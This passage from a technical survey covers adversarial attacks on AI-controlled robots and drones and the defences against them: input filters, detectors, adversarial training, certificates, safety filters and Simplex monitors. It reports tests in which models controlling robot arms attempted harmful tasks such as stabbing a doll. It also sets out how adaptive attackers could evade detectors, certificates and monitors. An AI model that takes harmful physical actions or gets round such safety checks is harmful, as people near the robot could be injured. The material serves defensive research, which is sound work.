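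Burbano and colleagues propose filters for the model's input and output, training that teaches models to resist such signs, and certificates adapted from work on patches, but they tested none of them. UC Santa Cruz also reports plans to authenticate text and to check whether an instruction fits the robot's mission. A mission check could stop a drone from obeying a sign that tells it to abandon its search. It would help less against a false label on a decoy car, because the mission requires the drone to follow the car with that label.

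### Images that hide a danger

Altered images can also make a model carry out a dangerous instruction that it might otherwise refuse. Robocurve, a US company that evaluates robot safety, published a test of this, called RoboSpoof, in November 2026. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google controlled a pair of robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll with a knife, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two hazardous chemicals.

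Each model attempted each task 12 times in each of three conditions, for a total of 900 trials. The models received the original images, images blurred to imitate an unclear lens, or images the researchers had edited with AI to make the dangerous objects look harmless. In the edited images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals were labeled as ordinary drinks.

ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports 81 attempts out of 300 with the original images (27%), 263 with the blurred ones (about 88%) and 291 with the edited ones (97%). It also notes that the researchers had given the dangerous instruction beforehand, which in the doll task was to stab the object on the table.

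RoboSpoof therefore tests whether a model recognises that an action is dangerous. A targeted attack makes the model choose a new action, but here the requested movement stays the same and the altered image hides the reason to refuse it. A person controlling the arms from the edited video would probably have stabbed the "apple" too, so the 97% figure mainly shows that the edits concealed the danger.

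The result for blurred images reveals more about the models' judgement. The models went ahead in most trials even though no harmless object had replaced the doll in those images, so they seldom stopped because of poor visibility. A dirty lens could cause a similar problem without any attacker. Replacing a doll with an apple would require an attacker to control the video feed, and someone would still have to give an instruction that is dangerous in the real scene.

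The 27% for original images also doesn't measure how often such models attempt dangerous tasks in general. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports on RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve test. Despite the matching percentage in the headline, RoboHarm used unaltered images. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 177 of its 200 dangerous tasks, or about 89%. The two tests used different sets of models and shared only some tasks. Counting attempts also overstates the physical harm, since Fable completed 34 of its 80 attempts and Astra 60 of its 97.

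Better refusal training would do little against a convincing edit, because the model has no sign of danger to respond to. Protecting the video feed from tampering, or comparing it with a sensor the attacker hasn't altered, would address the cause. To handle blurred images, the robot could stop and ask for help when it can't identify an object, but it might then stop too often in ordinary poor light.

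## Making the policy itself resistant

Developers have four main ways to protect a policy against adversarial inputs. They can filter each image before the policy processes it, detect altered images, train the policy on adversarial inputs, or prove a bound on how much an input can change the outcome. Any of the first three may work well against existing patches but fail against an attacker who designs a new patch to overcome that defence.

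Researchers call an attack designed to defeat a specific defence an adaptive attack. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past thirteen published defences for image classifiers, whose developers had also tried to test them with adaptive attacks. If a defence is tested only against fixed patches made for the undefended policy, its success rate is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well it works.

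### Filtering the whole image

Wang and colleagues tested four simple filters against their patches. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. A median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, and Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every pixel. They tried each filter at several strengths, with and without a patch in the image, and concluded that their attacks could get past most of the filters.

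This is unsurprising, because such filters work better against faint perturbations than against patches. The strongest bit-depth setting kept 3 bits per colour, which leaves eight levels about 0.14 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding to these levels usually removes a change of 0.02, but a patch can change a value by 0.5, which is three or four levels. The widest blur used a window of 9 by 9 pixels, much smaller than a patch 50 pixels across.

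*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a similar test of its DURA patches, using JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and noise. Under the strongest compression, OpenVLA still failed in 90% of rollouts and π0-fast in 100%. With bit-depth reduction and noise, the failure rates were 98% to 100%.

Strong filters also remove detail that the policy needs to grasp an object, so the filters themselves may cause some of these failures. The paper compares them with failure rates of 23% and 14% for the policies with neither a patch nor a filter. The target match rate is more informative. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, it stayed close to its undefended level, so the filters seldom restored normal behaviour. The largest drops were for OpenVLA under the strongest compression and 3-bit colour.

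Neither test covers patches optimised with the filter in place, which would probably work even better. The attacker can treat the filter as one more image transformation, like a change of lighting or viewpoint, and average over it. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing one, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did against image-classifier defences in 2018. A query attack doesn't need this approximation, because the filter is part of the system that returns the actions.

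### Finding the patch and covering it

A more selective filter changes only the part of the image that seems to contain a patch. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for that part using the policy's own attention, the weights the network uses to combine information from different areas of the image. The method needs no retraining or second model.

RECLAIM first looks for areas of the image that hold the policy's steady attention. The arm and gripper also attract attention, so it calculates where they should appear from the joint angles and discounts those areas. It then tries several treatments on each remaining suspicious area and runs the policy on each edited image. A treatment scores well if it reduces attention to the area and, to a lesser extent, if it makes the policy more certain of its next action.

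Useful objects also attract the policy's attention, and covering one would ruin the task, so RECLAIM accepts a treatment only if a different kind of treatment in the same area leaves the policy's attention to the rest of the scene much the same. It stores recent treatments and retests them as the arm moves. If none passes, the policy receives the original image.

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on OpenVLA with 40 LIBERO tasks. Under Wang's action discrepancy attack, it raised the success rate from 0% to 52.9%. An accelerated version of PAD, an earlier method that locates patches with a separate segmentation model, reached 40.8%. Across four patch attacks, RECLAIM's success rate ranged from 38.3% to 54.6%. Zhu and colleagues also report at least one success on 95% of the tasks, but this measure is lenient because a robot that usually fails a task can still succeed once.

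RECLAIM's main drawback is that it is slow. It takes 549 milliseconds per control step on average, which limits the robot to fewer than two actions per second, compared with about six for OpenVLA alone. By the same comparison, PAD would take about 2.4 seconds per step.

All four attacks are older than the defence. One of them, UPA-RFAS, is designed to draw the model's attention to the patch, which should make the patch easier for RECLAIM to find. An adaptive attacker could instead add a penalty for attention to the patch, so that the patch changes the action without standing out. This might weaken the patch, but it would take an experiment to find out by how much.

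### Detecting an attack

A detector raises an alarm without changing the image. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) describes two detectors built for a simulated drone that used a depth image to fly around obstacles. The paper's attack added faint perturbations to this image for five steps in a row. The drone completed 97% of its runs normally and 35% under attack.

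That comparison exaggerates the damage. The 97% was measured with a separate rule that pushes the drone away from obstacles, and the researchers switched this rule off during the attacks. Without it, an unattacked drone completed 80% of its runs.

The detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. A perturbation too faint to notice in an image may still change which parts of the image determine the turn. The first detector examines SHAP values for every pixel. It classified 80% of images correctly, but calculating the values took about 13 seconds per step. The second tracks 48 values from inside the network over ten steps. It was about 90% accurate and added 0.02 seconds to the 0.05 seconds the policy needed.

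An accuracy of 90% would still cause many false alarms. The test used equal numbers of normal and attacked images, whereas a working drone would receive almost only normal ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of those, it would raise about ten alarms in an unattacked flight of 100 steps, and in the researchers' procedure an alarm stops the drone.

Hickling and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of attack. An attacker with access to a detector could add the detector's output to the loss function and search for an image that changes the turn and avoids an alarm. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used this approach to defeat ten detectors of adversarial inputs to image classifiers.

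A robot can also compare its camera image with readings from a sensor that a patch cannot affect. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses the robot's measurements of its own position, and the system intervenes when they don't match the image. Wang and colleagues had suggested something similar after noticing that some of their patches looked like robot joints.

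The table gives OpenVLA's success rates under attack, without and then with this defence, over 100 rollouts per suite. VLA-Hijack is a patch attack that interferes with the policy's perception of the robot's body. The classifier baseline is the one Wang and colleagues used.

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Hijack | 0% → 64% | 0% → 73% | 1% → 70% | 7% → 42% |
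| UPA-RFAS | 0% → 67% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 69% | 0% → 46% |
| Classifier baseline | 0% → 58% | 0% → 67% | 1% → 66% | 0% → 51% |

On LIBERO-Long, this is close to OpenVLA's 53.7% without an attack. On LIBERO-Spatial, a gap of about 20 points remains. The defence reportedly preserves normal performance.

These results also come from tests against existing attacks. An adaptive attacker would need a patch that changes the robot's action while the arm still appears to be where its joint sensors place it. This is a real restriction because the attacker does not control those sensors, but it may not stop a patch like the one in *TRAP*, which changes the object the robot reaches for and works without disguising the arm.

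A robot must still act after an alarm, but Hickling and colleagues acknowledge that their drone has no way to recover the right action. They describe a 2017 method by Lin and colleagues that predicts each new video frame and can use the prediction in place of an altered frame. This works for simple games but would be difficult in a changing outdoor scene.

Removing the patch may also come too late, because the arm may already be in a position that is rare in the policy's training data or have knocked over the object it needs. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) examines how well policies recover after a patch disappears. It uses matched, unoptimised disturbances as a control, because any long interruption could leave the robot in a bad position.

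### Retraining the visual encoder

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) developed the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) and used its patches to retrain OpenVLA's visual encoder. The attack is untargeted and is designed to scramble the features that the encoder produces. It requires the parameters of the model's encoders, but not those of the language model that chooses the action.

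Let pᵢ be the encoder's vector for the i-th small square of the ordinary image and p′ᵢ the vector for the same square when the patch is present. The first part of the attack's objective is

L_patch = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

where N is the number of squares, cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. The fraction is high when each vector is more similar to its own counterpart than to those of other squares. The attacker maximises L_patch, which makes the fraction small, so the features no longer correspond to the right parts of the scene.

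The second part concerns the instruction. If wⱼ is the vector for word j, then

L_align = average over i and j of |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ)|

This measures how much the patch changes the relationship between the picture and the words. In an ordinary image, for example, the squares showing a bowl may have vectors similar to the vector for the word "bowl". The attack maximises a weighted sum of the two parts over many images.

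To defend the model, the researchers keep a copy of the original encoder, E₀, and train a new one, E, to minimise

α · ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + (1 − α) · ‖E(x with patch) − E₀(x)‖²

The first term keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged, so the rest of OpenVLA can use the new encoder without retraining. The second term trains the encoder to produce those same features when a patch is present. The patches come from every stage of the EDPA search, and the search restarts regularly so that the encoder learns to resist more than one pattern.

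The table shows task failure rates before and after retraining, each averaged over three runs of the LIBERO tests. The last column shows the average across the four suites.

| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% → 17.9% | 12.0% → 17.3% | 26.9% → 22.8% | 48.1% → 49.0% | 25.3% → 26.8% |
| Random noise | 34.8% → 19.4% | 39.2% → 16.0% | 37.9% → 23.0% | 74.9% → 50.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% |
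| EDPA | 100% → 39.4% | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 73.9% | 100% → 91.2% | 100% → 65.8% |
| Wang's action discrepancy attack | 98.9% → 65.4% | 92.5% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.6% | 99.6% → 97.4% | 97.4% → 78.3% |
| Wang's position-aware attack | 99.1% → 46.6% | 92.1% → 43.9% | 98.9% → 68.3% | 99.6% → 86.7% | 97.4% → 61.4% |

Retraining reduced normal performance only slightly and almost eliminated the effect of random noise. Accidental distractions are more common than attacks, so retraining could be worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked the robot. The random patch disrupted the original model much more in these tests than in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the failure rate was 28.3%. Wang and colleagues placed their patches where they did not cover anything important, whereas Xu and colleagues note that theirs may sometimes hide an object.

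The defence was weaker against optimised patches. On the Long suite, the robot still failed in more than 86% of rollouts under every attack. On average, Wang's action discrepancy attack did more damage to the retrained model than EDPA did, perhaps because it targets the action directly and the encoder never trained on its patches. On the Goal suite, retraining reduced the robot's failure rate under this attack by only 7 percentage points.

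The table does not show whether the patches were made for the original encoder or optimised against the retrained one. If the tests used the old patches, an adaptive attacker would probably cause more failures. Retraining changes the gradients but does not hide them, so anyone with the new parameters can search for new patches.

Xu and colleagues also ran the attack, without the defence, on two policies that use a second camera on the robot's wrist. Average failure rates rose from 2.8% to 64.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.7% to 46.1% for π0. Random patches produced failure rates of 14.3% and 19.4%. The researchers suggest that a second viewpoint may make a policy more robust, although these models also differ from OpenVLA in other ways. They optimised a separate patch for each camera, and no single object on a table could reproduce both. Tae and Lee found that an attack using a different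 loss can make π0 fail far more often than it did here.

### Reusing a defence on new tasks

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each training step includes a search for a damaging input. *RobustVLA* (2025), which trains on perturbed actions as well as perturbed images, reports that longer searches make the training more effective but need more memory and time. It also reports that training on small perturbations gave strong robustness against larger noise, which would limit the memory and time needed. However, a policy that resists noise may still be vulnerable to a patch.

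A company that adapts one base model to many tasks would have to repeat this training for each version. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training once could be enough. They subtract an encoder's weights before adversarial training from its weights afterward, then add the difference to the encoder of a policy for another task, with no adversarial training on that task.

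Even a difference learned on a single task improved robustness on others. Combining several differences is harder because averaging them makes the result too short. For example, the average of two differences of length 1 at right angles to each other has length 0.71. The proposed method, SN-TRV, keeps the direction of the average but sets its length using the lengths of the original differences. It adds no computation when the robot runs.

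The evaluation covers three VLA designs and both fixed and adaptive attacks. SN-TRV was more robust than simple averaging, but it covers only some kinds of attack. On a physical PiPER arm, the defence raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%. This is evidence that a defence can work outside a simulator, but the robot still failed more than half the time.

### Penalising sensitive actions

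In reinforcement learning, the developer can make resistance part of the training objective. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who formalised attacks on observations in 2020, added a penalty for policies that change their action when the observation changes slightly. In simplified form, training minimises

ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ near s of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where s is a true observation and ŝ any altered version within the permitted distance. D measures the difference between the policy's action probabilities for the two, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy outputs a single velocity, D can be the squared difference between the velocities. During training, the computer searches for the altered observation that changes the action most, or calculates an upper limit on the change, and then adjusts the policy to reduce it.

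The penalty has a theoretical basis. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can reduce the policy's expected total reward by at most a constant times the largest change in its action probabilities. But with a typical discount of 0.99 per step, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward for one step, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the bound is useful only when the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. The theorem is a reason to think reducing sensitivity should help, but it rarely guarantees much about a real policy.

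A strong penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to differences that matter. A drone may need to turn when an obstacle is 2 m away and fly straight on when it is 2.2 m away. If the permitted perturbation covers that gap, the policy has to act similarly in both cases, so it must turn early or risk turning late. The penalty gives no protection against perturbations larger than the permitted size, and a patch usually far exceeds a limit meant for faint perturbations.

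An adaptive attacker can plan over many steps, as in the learned attacks on simulated robots. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained such an attacker to choose the observations that most reduce the policy's total reward. It was much stronger than earlier attacks that optimized each step separately. They then trained the policy against this attacker, alternately updating one while keeping the other fixed.

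A policy can be trained against a second network that learns to attack it and adapts as the policy changes. Training the second network takes extra computation, and the policy may still do badly against an attacker that did not arise in training. Zhang and colleagues found that policies with a memory of earlier observations could be more robust, possibly because a single false reading is easier to recognise when it contradicts the previous few.

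### Protecting behaviour as well as reward

These defences protect the reward, but an attacker who wants a particular behaviour may have no reason to reduce it. Suppose a drone earns 1 point for delivering a parcel and can fly along a river or over a crowded square. Both routes take equally long, so they earn the same reward. An attacker trained to lower the reward would never learn to send the drone over the square, and a policy trained against that attacker would not learn to resist being sent there.

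A robot arm has the same problem if its reward depends only on where the object ends up, because swinging a knife past someone's face on the way doesn't lower the reward. Developers could add a penalty for each dangerous behaviour, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

Yamabe and colleagues designed their defence for attackers who specify a behaviour. It penalises changes in the action under altered observations, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, and this part does not depend on reward. If the drone's actions hardly change, it stays on its normal route whatever the attacker prefers. The new element is a weight that decreases over the rollout:

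penalty = Σₜ γᵗ · max over ŝₜ near sₜ of D(π(·|sₜ), π(·|ŝₜ))

with γ slightly below 1. The weighting follows from their proof that sensitivity matters most at the start. It also leaves the policy freer to respond to small differences later on, which helps to preserve normal performance.

The weighting could be a weakness when the harm comes from a single late action. With γ = 0.99, the weight at step 300 is about 5% of its initial value. A robot that picks up a tool early and carries it for a long time may have the least protection when opening the gripper would do the most harm. For such a task, a developer might give more weight to the steps in which the robot is holding something.

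### A guarantee from added noise

The defences so far depend on tests or on bounds too loose to use. A certificate gives a proven limit that holds for every attack of a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Kumar, Levine and Feizi developed a certificate for complete rollouts in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

One defense adds fresh random noise to every observation before the policy processes it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, noisy versions of the true and altered observations overlap heavily, so no policy can reliably tell them apart. This argument was already familiar from image classifiers, and researchers extended it to an attacker who chooses each change after seeing what happened earlier in the rollout.

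Let p be the success rate with noise but no attack, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and B the total size of the attacker's changes. This total is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes in the rollout. The success rate under attack is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If both σ and B are 0.2, subtracting 1 leaves 0.28, and the guaranteed success rate is about 61%.

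The same calculation can protect against a chosen harm if "success" means that the harm does not occur. If a robot avoids dropping its load in 99% of noisy rollouts, an attacker with the same limit can't reduce that rate below about 91%. This definition avoids the problem with reward, but the developer must again name the harm in advance.

The guarantee covers only small attacks. A patch over 5% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels changes about 7,500 values. If each changes by 0.5, the size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, in one frame. With σ = 0.2, the formula subtracts more than 200 from 1.28, so there is no guarantee. Noise strong enough to cover the patch would make the image useless to the policy.

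Even an invisible perturbation can exceed the limit. Changing all 150,528 colour values in an image by one step on a 256-level scale amounts to about 1.5, over seven times the total of 0.2 allowed for the whole rollout. The method is therefore better suited to policies that take a few joint angles or position readings as input than to policies that use camera images.

### Certificates for patches

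A certificate for patches can assume a limit on the area the attacker controls instead of the size of the change. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on UPA-RFAS, developed one for VLAs in *CertVLA*. The attacker may put any colours inside one connected region, which must fit within a square of known size in each camera image and may move between frames.

CertVLA covers parts of the image with masks, using enough positions that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is, but the defender doesn't know which one. PatchCleanser, an earlier method for classifiers, solves this by comparing the labels the model gives under different masks. A robot's actions are continuous and will differ slightly under every mask, so CertVLA has to determine how much difference is normal.

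Let Aᵢ be the action chunk the policy produces with mask i, and Aᵢⱼ the one it produces when mask j is added. CertVLA accepts Aᵢ only if, for every j,

d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · Qᵢⱼ

where d is the distance between the chunks, Qᵢⱼ is the usual difference for that pair of masks in unattacked rollouts, and τ is a shared tolerance. (A tiny constant added to Qᵢⱼ avoids division by zero elsewhere in the method.) One of the second masks must hide the patch completely, and the action computed with that mask can't depend on the patch's colours. An accepted action is therefore always close to one the attacker did not influence. The argument holds for any pattern, even one made by an attacker who knows every detail of the defence.

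To set τ, the researchers run the policy without attacks and record, for each rollout, the smallest tolerance that would have let the whole rollout pass. With 99 rollouts and a permitted rejection rate of 10%, τ is the 90th smallest of these values. A new unattacked rollout from the same conditions then passes with at least 90% probability. Allowing fewer rejections requires a larger τ, which lets an attacker do more without being rejected.

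The guarantee concerns only the action the policy would choose with parts of the image hidden, and that action may be wrong. Lu and colleagues therefore state that the certificate implies success only if the policy would complete the task under such masks. They also do not promise that an attacked rollout will receive a certificate. If no action passes, the system returns an uncertified one, and an operator has to decide whether the robot should use it or stop.

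Checking all the pairs takes time. With nine masks, a decision could require up to 91 runs of the policy, or about 15 seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed. If the first mask passes every check, 11 runs are enough, but they still take about 2 seconds. Running the checks in parallel would be faster but require more hardware. A policy that outputs long action chunks would need the checks less often because it makes fewer decisions.

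The size limit also matters in practice because a patch appears twice as wide when a wrist camera halves its distance from it, and may no longer fit inside the permitted square. Two separate patches, a patterned tablecloth or a perturbation across the whole frame would also fall outside the guarantee. The researchers tested CertVLA against patches in simulation and on a real robot, but against altered textures only in simulation.

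CertVLA's distance measure may leave a gap for an attacker who wants one specific action. The distance d averages over all the movement dimensions and all the actions the robot will execute from the chunk. If the robot executes eight actions with seven dimensions each, completely reversing the gripper command in one of them adds at most 1/56, or about 0.018, to the average. A tolerance large enough for ordinary variation in the arm's path might therefore allow the gripper to open. A separate, stricter limit on the gripper would close this gap, but the system would probably reject more normal rollouts.

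## Limits and checks outside the policy

No defence built into a policy stops every patch, so a robot also needs protection that still works when the policy chooses a harmful action. To protect people, industrial arms have long had emergency stops and fixed limits on speed, force and the space they may enter. A safety filter sits outside the policy and changes or blocks actions that break a stated limit.

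Some of these limits need no camera. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's position and speed, so a conventional program can keep the hand within the space above a table whatever the policy outputs. Torque sensors can detect when the arm hits something. A patch on the table affects none of these readings. Protecting a person is harder because the system has to locate the person. A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat can do this, and a printed pattern is unlikely to fool either.

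A fixed limit has to be strict enough for the most dangerous situation, so it restricts the robot more than necessary in safer ones. A drone limited to a descent speed of 0.5 m/s lands gently but takes at least 100 seconds to come down from 50 m. Designers therefore often let the limit vary with the robot's state.

### A speed limit that depends on height

A control barrier function is a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, together with a rule for how fast it may fall. For a drone that must not hit the ground, the quantity can simply be its height h. The rule is

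dh/dt ≥ −a · h

where a is a constant that the designer chooses. In other words, the drone may descend no faster than a·h. With a = 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 m/s at a height of 4 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m. At 50 m it is 25 m/s, faster than most drones can descend, so the rule hardly matters until the ground is near.

If the policy requests 3 m/s at 4 m, the filter reduces it to 2 m/s, the nearest permitted value. A request to climb passes unchanged. Suppose an attacker makes the policy request full descent at every step. Solving the equation shows that the height after t seconds is still at least

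h₀ · e^(−at)

where h₀ is the starting height. A drone that starts at 4 m is still at about 1.5 m after two seconds and 0.5 m after four. The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker fooled the policy or what the patch looks like, which is the great advantage over defences inside the policy.

A computer applies the rule in steps. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) gives a form in which the next value must be at least (1 − γ) times the present one, with γ between 0 and 1. At 20 steps per second, a = 0.5 corresponds to a γ of about 0.025, so the drone may lose up to about 2.5% of its remaining height in each step.

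A drone that always obeyed this rule would never quite land, so the designer has to add an exception for landing. The policy should not control that exception, because an attacker who fooled the policy could then switch off the limit.

### When the filter's readings are false

The altitude rule fails if the drone's height reading is wrong. If the altimeter reads 10 m when the drone is at 2 m, the filter allows a descent at 5 m/s instead of 1 m/s. If the reading stays 8 m too high, the drone can reach the ground in less than half a second, still moving at 4 m/s, without exceeding the limit the filter computed.

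Tan and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure on a real drone. A conventional controller flew it around a loop inside a square 6 m wide, with a barrier filter to keep it from crossing the edges. The researchers altered one position reading in four ways. Random noise did not take the drone out of the square, but replacing the reading with a constant, scaling it or shifting it did, even though the filter was running throughout.

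The secure safety filter uses duplicate readings of a drone's position and velocity and assumes that at most one reading is false. Any reading could be the false one, so the filter leaves out each in turn and checks whether the rest agree with each other and with the drone's recent movements and commands. Each combination that agrees gives a plausible position. The filter then permits only commands that are safe for all the plausible positions.

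In the altitude example, if one altimeter read 10 m, another read 2 m, and the filter could rule out neither, it would permit a descent speed of 1 m/s. Raising one reading would therefore not help an attacker cause a crash. Lowering one would make the drone descend more slowly than necessary, which could delay a delivery but not cause an impact.

With this filter active, the drone returned to the square under every attack that had taken it outside. Under the shifted reading, it also stayed farther from one edge than necessary. This is probably because a constant shift is consistent with the measured velocity, so the false position remains plausible, whereas a reading stuck at one value conflicts with the velocity as soon as the drone moves.

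Although the drone carried two sets of sensors, the researchers made the second set of readings by copying the first in software and altering the copy. This made the flight test easier than a real attack in one respect, because real sensors disagree slightly even when nobody is attacking them. Tan and colleagues also show flight paths but do not report success rates over repeated flights. When no command is safe for every plausible position, their system commands zero velocity, which makes sense in an open square but would not protect a drone from an approaching vehicle.

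Copies of the same sensor can also fail together. Two GPS receivers on one drone would both pick up a counterfeit signal, and two cameras can both see the same patch. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that identical copies of a learned component likewise share design faults, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. To check a barometer's altitude reading, for example, a downward-pointing laser rangefinder would be better than a second barometer.

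### Allowing for an attack on the camera

Sometimes the filter has to rely on a camera. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, therefore calculate how wrong a learned position estimate could be. They assume the attacker can change each input value by no more than ε. At every step, a verification program computes the range of positions the network could return if the image were changed within this limit. The filter adds the network's ordinary error to this range to get a set X̄ that must contain the true state.

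A command u passes if

min over s in X̄ and d of V(f(s, u, d)) ≥ 0

Here f gives the next state, and d stands for disturbances such as wind. V(s) is negative if some sequence of disturbances, starting from state s, could cause an accident no matter what the controller did. If the command fails the test, the filter replaces it with the command that has the best worst-case outcome.

In a simulation, an aircraft taxied along a runway using a network that estimated its position from camera images. A targeted attack on the images steered it off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the altered images. In another test, false distance readings made a vehicle's estimated position drift towards the centre of its permitted area, so the controller drove the vehicle outwards. An ordinary filter of the same kind let some vehicles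 cross the boundary, while GUARDIAN kept all of them inside.

This is the most direct test of a safety filter against adversarial inputs to a learned network, though the network estimated a position and a conventional controller chose the movement. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, compared with 224 by 224 for OpenVLA. V also takes a lot of computation because the usual method calculates it on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, the aircraft's three dimensions need a million values. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions if the state includes joint speeds, so it would need 10²⁸ values.

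The designer must also know ε in advance. As with noise-based certificates, a value small enough to be useful will not cover an adversarial patch.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simpler test for filters on humanoid robots. The test adds random noise to the distances between the robot and obstacles, or delays them by up to ten simulation steps. Despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title, the test doesn't search for the most damaging error, so a filter that passes could still fail against an attacker.

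### Filters for learned policies

Opening a gripper above a person does not break any speed, force or workspace limit, so a filter has to check the situation as well as the command.

The filter could allow the gripper to open only after a table begins to support the object. A force sensor in the wrist can detect this without a camera, because the weight it measures drops. This rule would have prevented a patch from making the robot release a tool in mid-air. It would also stop the robot from dropping rubbish into a bin, so the designer would have to permit releases over certain fixed places.

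Writing a rule for every harm soon becomes impractical. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores filters that take a rule written in ordinary words. A learned network estimates from the camera image whether the policy's next action would satisfy the rule. If not, a second learned policy, trained to stay safe, takes over. Such a filter could in principle cover hazards like a knife near a face or a gripper above a person. But the filter also relies on a camera image, so a patch might fool both it and the policy. An attacker with access to both networks could search for such a patch, much as attackers have done with detectors.

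The filter may depend even more closely on the policy. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a safety filter guided by the VLA's own attention, which avoids training a separate vision system. But some patches are designed to draw the policy's attention, so the filter and the policy could lose track of the real hazard at the same time.

Filters for VLAs do not prevent every accident, even with perfect information. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports tests of a filter that used an exact simulator to look ahead. Across eight policy-benchmark pairs, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The tests included no attacker, and a robot in a real kitchen has no exact simulator, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect under attack.

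Filters can also disrupt the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a corrected action can take a policy into situations that its demonstrations did not include. The policy may then make more mistakes, which the filter has to correct. The paper proposes collecting more varied demonstrations. An attacker could exploit this to stop a robot from working even if the filter prevented every collision.

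The guarantee also depends on the filter's settings. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, found that ordinary task requests could cause all seven filters they tested on humanoid robots to fail, because the correct settings vary with the task and surroundings. Many filters check only the current step, so a series of individually safe corrections can lead to a position where no command is safe.

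### Switching to a simpler controller

A system can disconnect the policy instead of correcting individual actions. In a Simplex architecture, a monitor tracks the robot's state and switches to a simpler controller when the robot gets close to an unsafe state. Engineers can analyse the simpler controller thoroughly because it only has to bring the robot to a stop or keep it stable.

The monitor must switch to the simpler backup controller while that controller can still recover. A rover moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the rover travels another 0.4 m before braking, so the monitor must act at least 1.4 m from a wall. The set of states from which the backup controller can recover is called its region of attraction. A cautious estimate of this region is safe but makes the monitor interrupt the policy more often.

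Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the neural network and the safety functions on one chip but in separate virtual machines. The safety virtual machine controls the sensors and motors and contains the monitor and the backup controller. An attacker who breaks into the larger operating system that runs the network therefore doesn't automatically gain control of the motors. The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a wheeled rover. The monitor used a calculated region of attraction for the pendulum, and limits on speed, position and distance from obstacles for the rover. They report that the backup controller prevented failures caused by the neural network.

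Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, let the system choose among several backup controllers to suit the situation. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults, including with a controller trained by behavioural cloning. Such faults are useful tests, but an attacker would look for the inputs that the monitor handles worst.

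Adversarial patches make fallback harder because a patch left on a table stays there, while a fault may pass. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the monitor returns control to the network when the situation is safe again, and the network may then repeat the action that caused the switch. After a few switches in a short time, the robot should probably wait for a person.

A patch can also work without putting the robot in a state that the monitor flags as dangerous. If the robot picks up a knife instead of a carrot, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, its speed and position can stay within every limit. A drone's backup controller also needs correct sensor readings. In Erba and colleagues' simulations, drones crashed even after the autopilot detected a constant false reading.

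### Commands altered after the policy

*ASGARD* protects a drone from an attacker who overwrites the policy's commands in memory before they reach the motors. It places a small neural network, called a monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor receives every command and outputs a replacement, which should match the one it received if nobody has changed it.

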